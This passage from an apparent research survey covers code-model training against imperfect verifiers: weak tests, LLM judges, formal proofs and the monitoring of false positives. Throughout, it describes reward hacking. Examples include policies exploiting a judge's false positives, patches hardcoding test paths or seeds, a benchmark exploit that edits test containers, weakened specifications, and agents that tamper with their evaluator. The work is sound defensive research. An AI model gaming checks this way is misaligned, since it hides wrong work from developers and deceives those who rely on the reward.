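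Given the longer runs, models of this size are unlikely to exploit these tests quickly. However, those runs covered only about six groups per task, on the same 250 short tasks, and a much larger, stronger model may find gaps in the tests that a small one never reaches.

### Self-judging in mathematics

Evidence from outside code shows that a judge's false positives can spread quickly. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K questions with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the model's own verdicts as the only signal to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou also had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge's acceptance rate on new questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy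 barely changed. In a repetition with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs. The effect also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. With reasoning allowed and accuracy at 84%, the gap after training was only about nine points.

### Why the weak tests did less harm than the weak judge

Training on the original MBPP tests hurt the performance of Zhang's models little or not at all, while Qwen3 8B peaked about 20 points lower when trained with the 4B judge than with executed tests. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

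One difference is the amount of training. If the judge runs used the same batch size as the other MBPP runs by Plesner and colleagues, the policy had produced about 31,000 rollouts by the time the 4B run peaked and began to decline, nearly five times as many as in one of Zhang's 400-step runs. Training on executed tests also raised Qwen3 8B's score by 41 points, compared with only about two for Zhang's models, so there was a larger gain to lose.

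The original tests were also a fairly good verifier on average. If every program that failed either set of tests was wrong, the original tests accepted about 18% of the wrong programs in the Qwen runs. The rate was about 9% counting only the false positives that Zhang confirmed. These rates put J, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs, between about 0.8 and 0.9, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts continued learning. J can't be calculated for the 4B judge from only its recall and precision on a changing set of programs. In the same training setup, the 30B judge did little or no harm, so using a judge doesn't always cause a large loss.

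Whether errors repeat across tasks probably matters too. Gaps in tests are specific to a task, while a judge can miss the same kind of mistake on many tasks. Training on any of those tasks then reinforces the same behavior, so the policy can learn it without seeing any one task often.

The mathematics experiment supports this explanation over one based only on the amount of training. Zhou trained on 128 questions per round with four answers to each, about 1,000 answers in all, far fewer than in Zhang's runs. Yet the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91% on questions the model had not trained on. Zhou used a different training method and allowed the model almost no reasoning, so the number of answers isn't a fair way to compare how much the two policies changed. The experiment does show that a judge's false positives can spread to new problems after training on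 very little data.

Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The policy trained on the 4B judge had five to eight times as many parameters as Zhang's models, and its answers could be more than six times as long, so it may have been better at finding whatever the judge accepted. A direct comparison would train the same policy on the same tasks with each reward, run both sets of tests on every rollout, and also have the judge score programs for new tasks. If the judge's errors spread across tasks, its false-positive rate should rise on the new tasks too, while false positives from weak tests should stay confined to tasks whose tests have gaps.

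## Reducing false positives and noticing them during training

In the training experiments, a weak judge did considerable harm, while weak tests did little that could be measured. Most remedies for either problem change the verifier before training starts. Researchers have tried only a few of these remedies in a training run on code, and the evidence for the others comes from fixed sets of programs or from training on mathematics. A developer who has tests should begin by repairing them, because a test repaired to reject a wrong program will reject it every time.

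### Repairing the tests

Faults in the software that runs the tests are worth fixing first, because a single fault can affect every task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, without solving any of them. The benchmarks relied on output from tests run in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Restoring the original test files after applying a patch, and requiring every expected test to report a pass, would remove much of this risk with little extra work.

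Gaps in individual suites take more work to find, but comparing each suite with a stronger one can show where to look. Zhang compared the original and extra MBPP tests on the untrained model's programs. The share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones predicted on which tasks false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi present this estimate as a measured result, but Zhang didn't repair any suite, and on some of the 18 tasks the extra tests were at fault. The method also needs a second, stronger suite, which most tasks lack.

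*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two audits of the benchmark's tasks. In the first, a language-model agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch and flagged six patterns, including changed behavior that no test exercises. In the second, the maintainers ran four agent configurations on every task and had a judge decide whether the model or the task caused each failure. Because the second audit starts from failures, it can reveal tests that reject correct patches but not tests that accept wrong ones. The work took about 50 minutes of engineering time for each task repaired or removed. When Rajan attacked a sample of tasks from the new version, wrong patches still passed on nearly a quarter of the tasks.

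### Tests written by a model

A model can write new tests much faster than an engineer, but many of these tests reject correct code. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block known wrong patches failed on the gold patch. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

Rajan therefore added a gate that runs each new test on the gold patch and discards any test that the patch fails. A judge then decided whether the surviving tests would block the wrong patch. When Rajan ran the tests, 16 of the judge's 42 verdicts that a test would block the patch turned out to be wrong. The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Gupta and Joshi cite this loop as having repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60, a figure that the current version of the audit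 doesn't support.

Running the code can settle both questions. Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch, and has obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data. A test can meet both conditions and still reject other correct patches. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) guard against this by keeping a test only if it also accepts every available patch that their audit didn't label a false positive.

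Their study is one of the few to test such repairs in training. The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of issues from Python repositories, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks. They matched the sets for difficulty and used three random seeds for each.

| Training tasks | Effect on held-out results |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | Baseline |
| Audited tasks, after repairing or removing those whose tests reject correct fixes | +2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, +2.7 on SWE-bench Pro |
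| Audited tasks with 493 new tests against false positives | No detectable change from the audited tasks |

The new tests caught about a quarter of the known false positives and lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. But when the researchers used the same tests to grade patches from the training run that hadn't included them, the reward fell by about as much. The lower reward therefore came from stricter grading, not from a change in the patches the model wrote.

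This agrees with Zhang's result on MBPP, where the much larger suite improved held-out performance by only 0.20 points. Neither experiment rules out a benefit from removing all false positives. In SWE-Gym, three quarters of the known ones still earned rewards, and 37.3% of the passing patches had no clear verdict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also mention a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, that reports gains from stronger tests, though in single runs. The evidence so far suggests that stronger tests make the reward a more accurate measure of performance, but that removing overly strict tests improves the trained model more.

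### Searching for false positives before training

A developer can also attack a verifier before training a policy against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to expose faults. Ray alters correct answers to make them wrong, then compares the verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter verifier. Answers that only the verifier under test accepts point to specific faults.

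For code, some of the altered programs hardcoded the visible tests' answers, printed the expected text instead of returning it, or failed on unusual inputs. The initial verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the right return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Timeouts and a check of the function's name removed no further false positives.

The method needs little compute and no GPU, but the zero false positives show only that the strict verifier rejected the kinds of mistake Ray had thought of. All 100 programs were incorrect, so this experiment couldn't show whether the added checks also rejected correct code. In a second experiment, the strict verifier accepted all four correct programs, but four are too few to settle the question. Ray warns that too much strictness can increase false negatives. Ray did not train a language model.

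A stronger search uses one model as the attacker and a second model to repair each gap the attacker finds. Rajan cites one such loop that lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

The same approach works for a judge, but the changes should alter the text of a wrong program without changing its behavior. Comments declaring the code correct, long variable names and unused functions are good candidates, given the results of Moon and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in mathematics in which researchers searched for short texts that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. A fresh search still found texts that the retrained judge accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

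### Having the judge solve the task first

To counter anchoring, Zhou makes the judge commit to its own solution before it assesses the candidate. For the LiveCodeBench problems, the judge first sketched an algorithm. In a control experiment, it had to write a complete program. The table shows the judge-truth gap when each judge chose among 16 candidates.

| Judge | No solution of its own | Sketch first | Complete program first |
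|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to its own solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24) but increased the 1.7B judge's. The results differ because the judges differ in their ability to solve the problems. Comparing a candidate with the judge's own solution exposes many faults when that solution is right, but when it is wrong, the comparison counts against correct candidates and in favor of wrong ones that share the mistake. Qwen3-1.7B solved only about 30% of these problems and had also written the candidates, so its own solution probably often contained the same error. Before adopting this method, a developer should measure how often the judge solves similar tasks that have tests.

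The gap also narrows when the judge rejects correct programs, so false positives may have fallen less than the 8B judge's improvement suggests. The method also uses a lot of compute. Zhou allowed up to 24,576 tokens for each solution and another 12,288 for the verdict.

Zhou used the method as a reward in training on GSM8K, not on code. The judge solved each question without seeing the candidate answer, and the reward was positive only if the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the policy's accuracy stayed nearly flat. Math answers are easier to compare than programs, because numbers can be checked directly and programs need inputs that bring out their differences.

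### Judges that run code, and verifiers that models write

A judge that runs the candidate program doesn't have to work out its behavior from the code. It still has to choose inputs and determine the correct outputs, so it can miss a bug for the same reasons a test suite can. Zhou suggests giving judges tools as an extension of the commit-first method but doesn't test this.

The SWE-Gym audit shows one way to combine execution with a model judge. A passing patch counted as wrong only if two models labeled it wrong and a script then confirmed the verdict. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the gold patch but a different output on the candidate patch. This protects correct patches from rejections based on imagined bugs, the main error that Jin and Chen found. However, it misses fixes that leave part of the issue unsolved without breaking anything that worked before.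 It also requires a gold patch and a working environment for every task.

Once an agent has written repository-specific rubrics, a verifier can grade patches against them without running code. Raghavendra and colleagues found that these rubrics improved selection among patches, but selection doesn't test whether a policy can learn to satisfy a rubric with wrong code. In medicine, Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge applied rubrics during training, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%.

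An agent can also write an executable verifier, a program that checks any solution to a given task. Yin and colleagues tested 19 models on 222 tasks, 47 of them from SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model only what a solver would see, then ran its verifiers on hidden correct and incorrect solutions. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. On the code tasks, they accepted 40.2% of the correct solutions on average.

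Most of these false negatives came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. Such a verifier has a false-positive rate of zero but is useless. In GRPO, it gives every rollout the same reward, which wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce wrong solutions. The agents often missed the problem because they tested their verifiers only on solutions that made the same mistaken assumption, or never confirmed that any correct solution passed. Running each verifier on one known correct solution would expose those that reject everything, and adding a second correct solution, written differently, would expose many that are too specific.

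Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried to improve such verifiers with better instructions. Their system, Veritas, tells the agent what evidence the verifier will have and asks it to check required outcomes, not implementation details. For example, a check should look for the right type of error, not its exact message. On SWE-bench Verified, its agreement with the official verdicts had a kappa of 0.720, compared with 0.693 for the best of seven general-purpose agent systems using the same model. The lead is small, and the researchers had developed Veritas on those tasks. The wrong candidates were also fairly artificial: each was either an empty patch or the gold patch with one of its added lines removed. Here too, the remaining errors were mainly rejections of correct work. Neither study used its verifiers in training.

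### Combining tests and a judge

The effect of adding a judge to the tests depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. The judge has about the same error rates as Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, accepting 26% of wrong programs and rejecting 5% of correct ones. The table assumes their errors are independent. J is again the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for wrong ones.

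| Rule | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| Both must accept | 2.6% | 14.5% | 0.83 |
| Either may accept | 33.4% | 0.5% | 0.66 |
| Judge used only on the 30% of tasks without tests | 14.8% | 8.5% | 0.77 |

Requiring both the tests and the judge to accept a program removes most false positives but also rejects more correct programs. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong programs that pass the tests, because their bugs are subtle, the combined false-positive rate is 6% and J falls to 0.795, slightly worse than with the tests alone. In that case, the rule makes sense only if false positives do more harm than false negatives. Running the judge only on programs that pass the tests gives the same verdicts with fewer judge runs.

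Two mathematics studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey consult a model only after a rule-based checker rejects an answer. One gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step, and the other gained 2.3 points with 25.7% more training time. This order suited those checkers because most of their mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It would make the verdicts worse for a test suite whose main fault is accepting wrong programs.

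Using the judge only on tasks without tests extends training to more tasks and leaves the tests' errors unchanged. But it exposes the policy to the judge's mistakes on those tasks, which could affect how the policy writes code on all tasks.

The third option is to add the scores:

reward = t + λ × s

Here t is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise, s is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the judge's weight. If λ is below 1, a failing program can't get a higher reward than a passing one. SWE-RM's combined reward and R2E-Gym's selection method follow the same principle. In R2E-Gym's method, the learned score only breaks ties.

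In GRPO, giving the judge's score a small weight λ doesn't always limit its effect. As with SWE-RM, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages when every program in a group fails the tests, and the same is true when every program passes. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, so even a weight of 0.01 doesn't shrink these advantages. A developer can leave out the judge's score in such groups, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

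Results from mathematics suggest that a weak verifier can still be useful if its judgments aren't final. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% helped when it weighted the votes for each answer but did harm when it filtered answers out. In another, the policy exploited a learned scorer when that scorer was the sole reward, but not when the researchers used it only for groups in which every answer failed.

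### Catching programs that game their tests

Judges may be better at spotting deliberate cheating than at finding ordinary bugs. Zhang reports that EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark of reward hacking, found that language-model judges detect unambiguous cases well. In such cases, the cheating is often visible in the code. One patch in Rajan's audit treated the exact path in the test as a special case, and another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. A judge can notice such code without working out what the rest of the program does.

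Less obvious cases are still difficult to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector of hacks by coding agents. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten trajectories at once, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that concerned the program's meaning. Most of the false positives on MBPP were honest mistakes and contained no cheating to detect. A cheating detector is therefore a useful addition to a judge of correctness but can't replace one.

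### Formal proof as the reward

Unlike most test suites, a proof covers every input. The developer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and the model writes the program and the annotations needed to prove that it meets the specification. A program verifier such as Dafny turns all of this into separate statements, called proof obligations, and checks that each one holds.

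Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used such a system as the reward in GRPO. Rewarding only complete proofs would give most early attempts the same score, so they also gave partial credit:

score = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes what it should prove) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes both checks)

Ω is the weighted share of obligations that the program satisfies. The researchers fix the number of obligations in advance, so the policy can't raise Ω by giving itself easier ones. The policy could also cheat by weakening the specification until the program satisfies it, or by adding a statement that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. The penalties make either choice score lower than an honest partial proof.

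On new tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward under the same settings, it reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. That test set may be small, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth. When the agent also had to write the repository patch, the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

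A proof can't catch an error that the specification allows. A plausible specification for the median function requires that at least half the numbers be less than or equal to the result, and at least half be greater than or equal to it. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the faulty function returns 3, which meets both conditions. It meets them for every non-empty list, so it could receive a valid proof. Checking that the specification hasn't changed would not help, because the specification was wrong from the start.

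Writing specifications also takes a lot of work. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof. The SWE-Proof proofs concern a separate Python model of the required behavior, not the project's own code, so grading the patches still required tests. Formal proof is therefore most practical for small, important functions whose requirements someone can state exactly.

### Correcting the reward during training

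If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula removes their average effect from the reward r:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

A wrong program then gets 0 on average and a correct one gets 1. Dividing by Qwen3-1.7B's J of about 0.44 also more than doubles the random variation in the reward. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so the methods that Gupta and Joshi survey apply their corrections after normalization. One of these methods needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward and up to 6.7 points with reward models.

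These results come from mathematics, and the methods assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every correct one equally likely to be rejected. Tests and judges for code violate this assumption. In Zhang's training runs, false positives were far more common on tasks with known leaks than on the others, so a correction based on the overall rate would be wrong for both groups. More fundamentally, the formula gives an accepted wrong program the same value as an accepted correct one, so it can't separate them within a group. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such correction failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, and nobody has tested these methods against errors that a policy can exploit.

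A more direct remedy is to use a trusted check for some of the training steps. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using the exact check every ten steps meant that a run that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact check every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger. For code, the trusted check could be an extended test suite that is too slow to run on every rollout. But once that suite supplies part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its gaps too, and the suite no longer provides an independent measurement.

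### Watching for false positives during training

Every training run therefore needs a second check that never contributes to the reward. This check should run on a sample of the programs that the reward verifier scores and on programs for tasks outside the training set. The usual warning sign is that the reward rises while held-out results stay flat or fall, but this pattern can have more than one cause. Comparing the reward with the second check's results on both sets of programs helps to distinguish the causes.

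| Training reward | Trusted check on the same programs | Trusted check on new tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is learning |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | It is overfitting to the training tasks |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The verifier accepts more wrong programs |
| Rises, but stays above the trusted check by a constant amount | Rises | Rises | The tests have gaps that the policy isn't exploiting further |

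The last row describes Zhang's runs.

The difference between the reward and the trusted result can stay the same while the false-positive rate rises, because it also depends on how many programs are wrong. If 70% are wrong and the verifier accepts 10% of those, false positives make up 7% of all programs. If the policy improves until only 20% are wrong but the verifier accepts 35% of them, false positives still make up 7%. A developer should therefore plot the false-positive rate itself at each check.

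These checks have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments where near misses were accepted, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, so a check every hundred steps would have come too late. A few clean checks early in the run aren't enough. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy tried to tamper with its evaluator, failed, stopped trying and later succeeded.

Program length can't reliably replace a trusted check. When Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts in mathematics, answers became much longer in the three runs where the judge's acceptance rate rose. But in the Qwen runs, the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter.

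If the trusted check supplies the final score, it should not also be used to choose the best checkpoint. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to choose checkpoints and reported results on 397 others. People should also read some programs that both checks accept, since none of these curves will show a bug that both checks miss.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with imperfect verifiers. Adapted to code, with some additions from the audits, it asks for the following:

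- The verifier's exact version, its full prompt and threshold, and the tests it runs, including whether extra tests replace the original ones or add to them.
- The false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own programs at the start and end of training, with intervals calculated over tasks and the share of missing verdicts.
- How the reference labels were checked, and how many test-rejected programs proved correct.
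- Whether errors cluster on particular tasks or follow properties of the program, and the results of a deliberate search for false positives. The attacking model should be named, because Rajan's rates more than doubled with a stronger one.
- The training reward beside the trusted result, for both the best and the final checkpoint.
- The number of runs and the variation between them, preferably for more than one family of models.
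- Results with a random reward and with a reward for correct formatting alone, which show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the verifier.
- The programs and verdicts themselves, so that others can apply a better test suite later.
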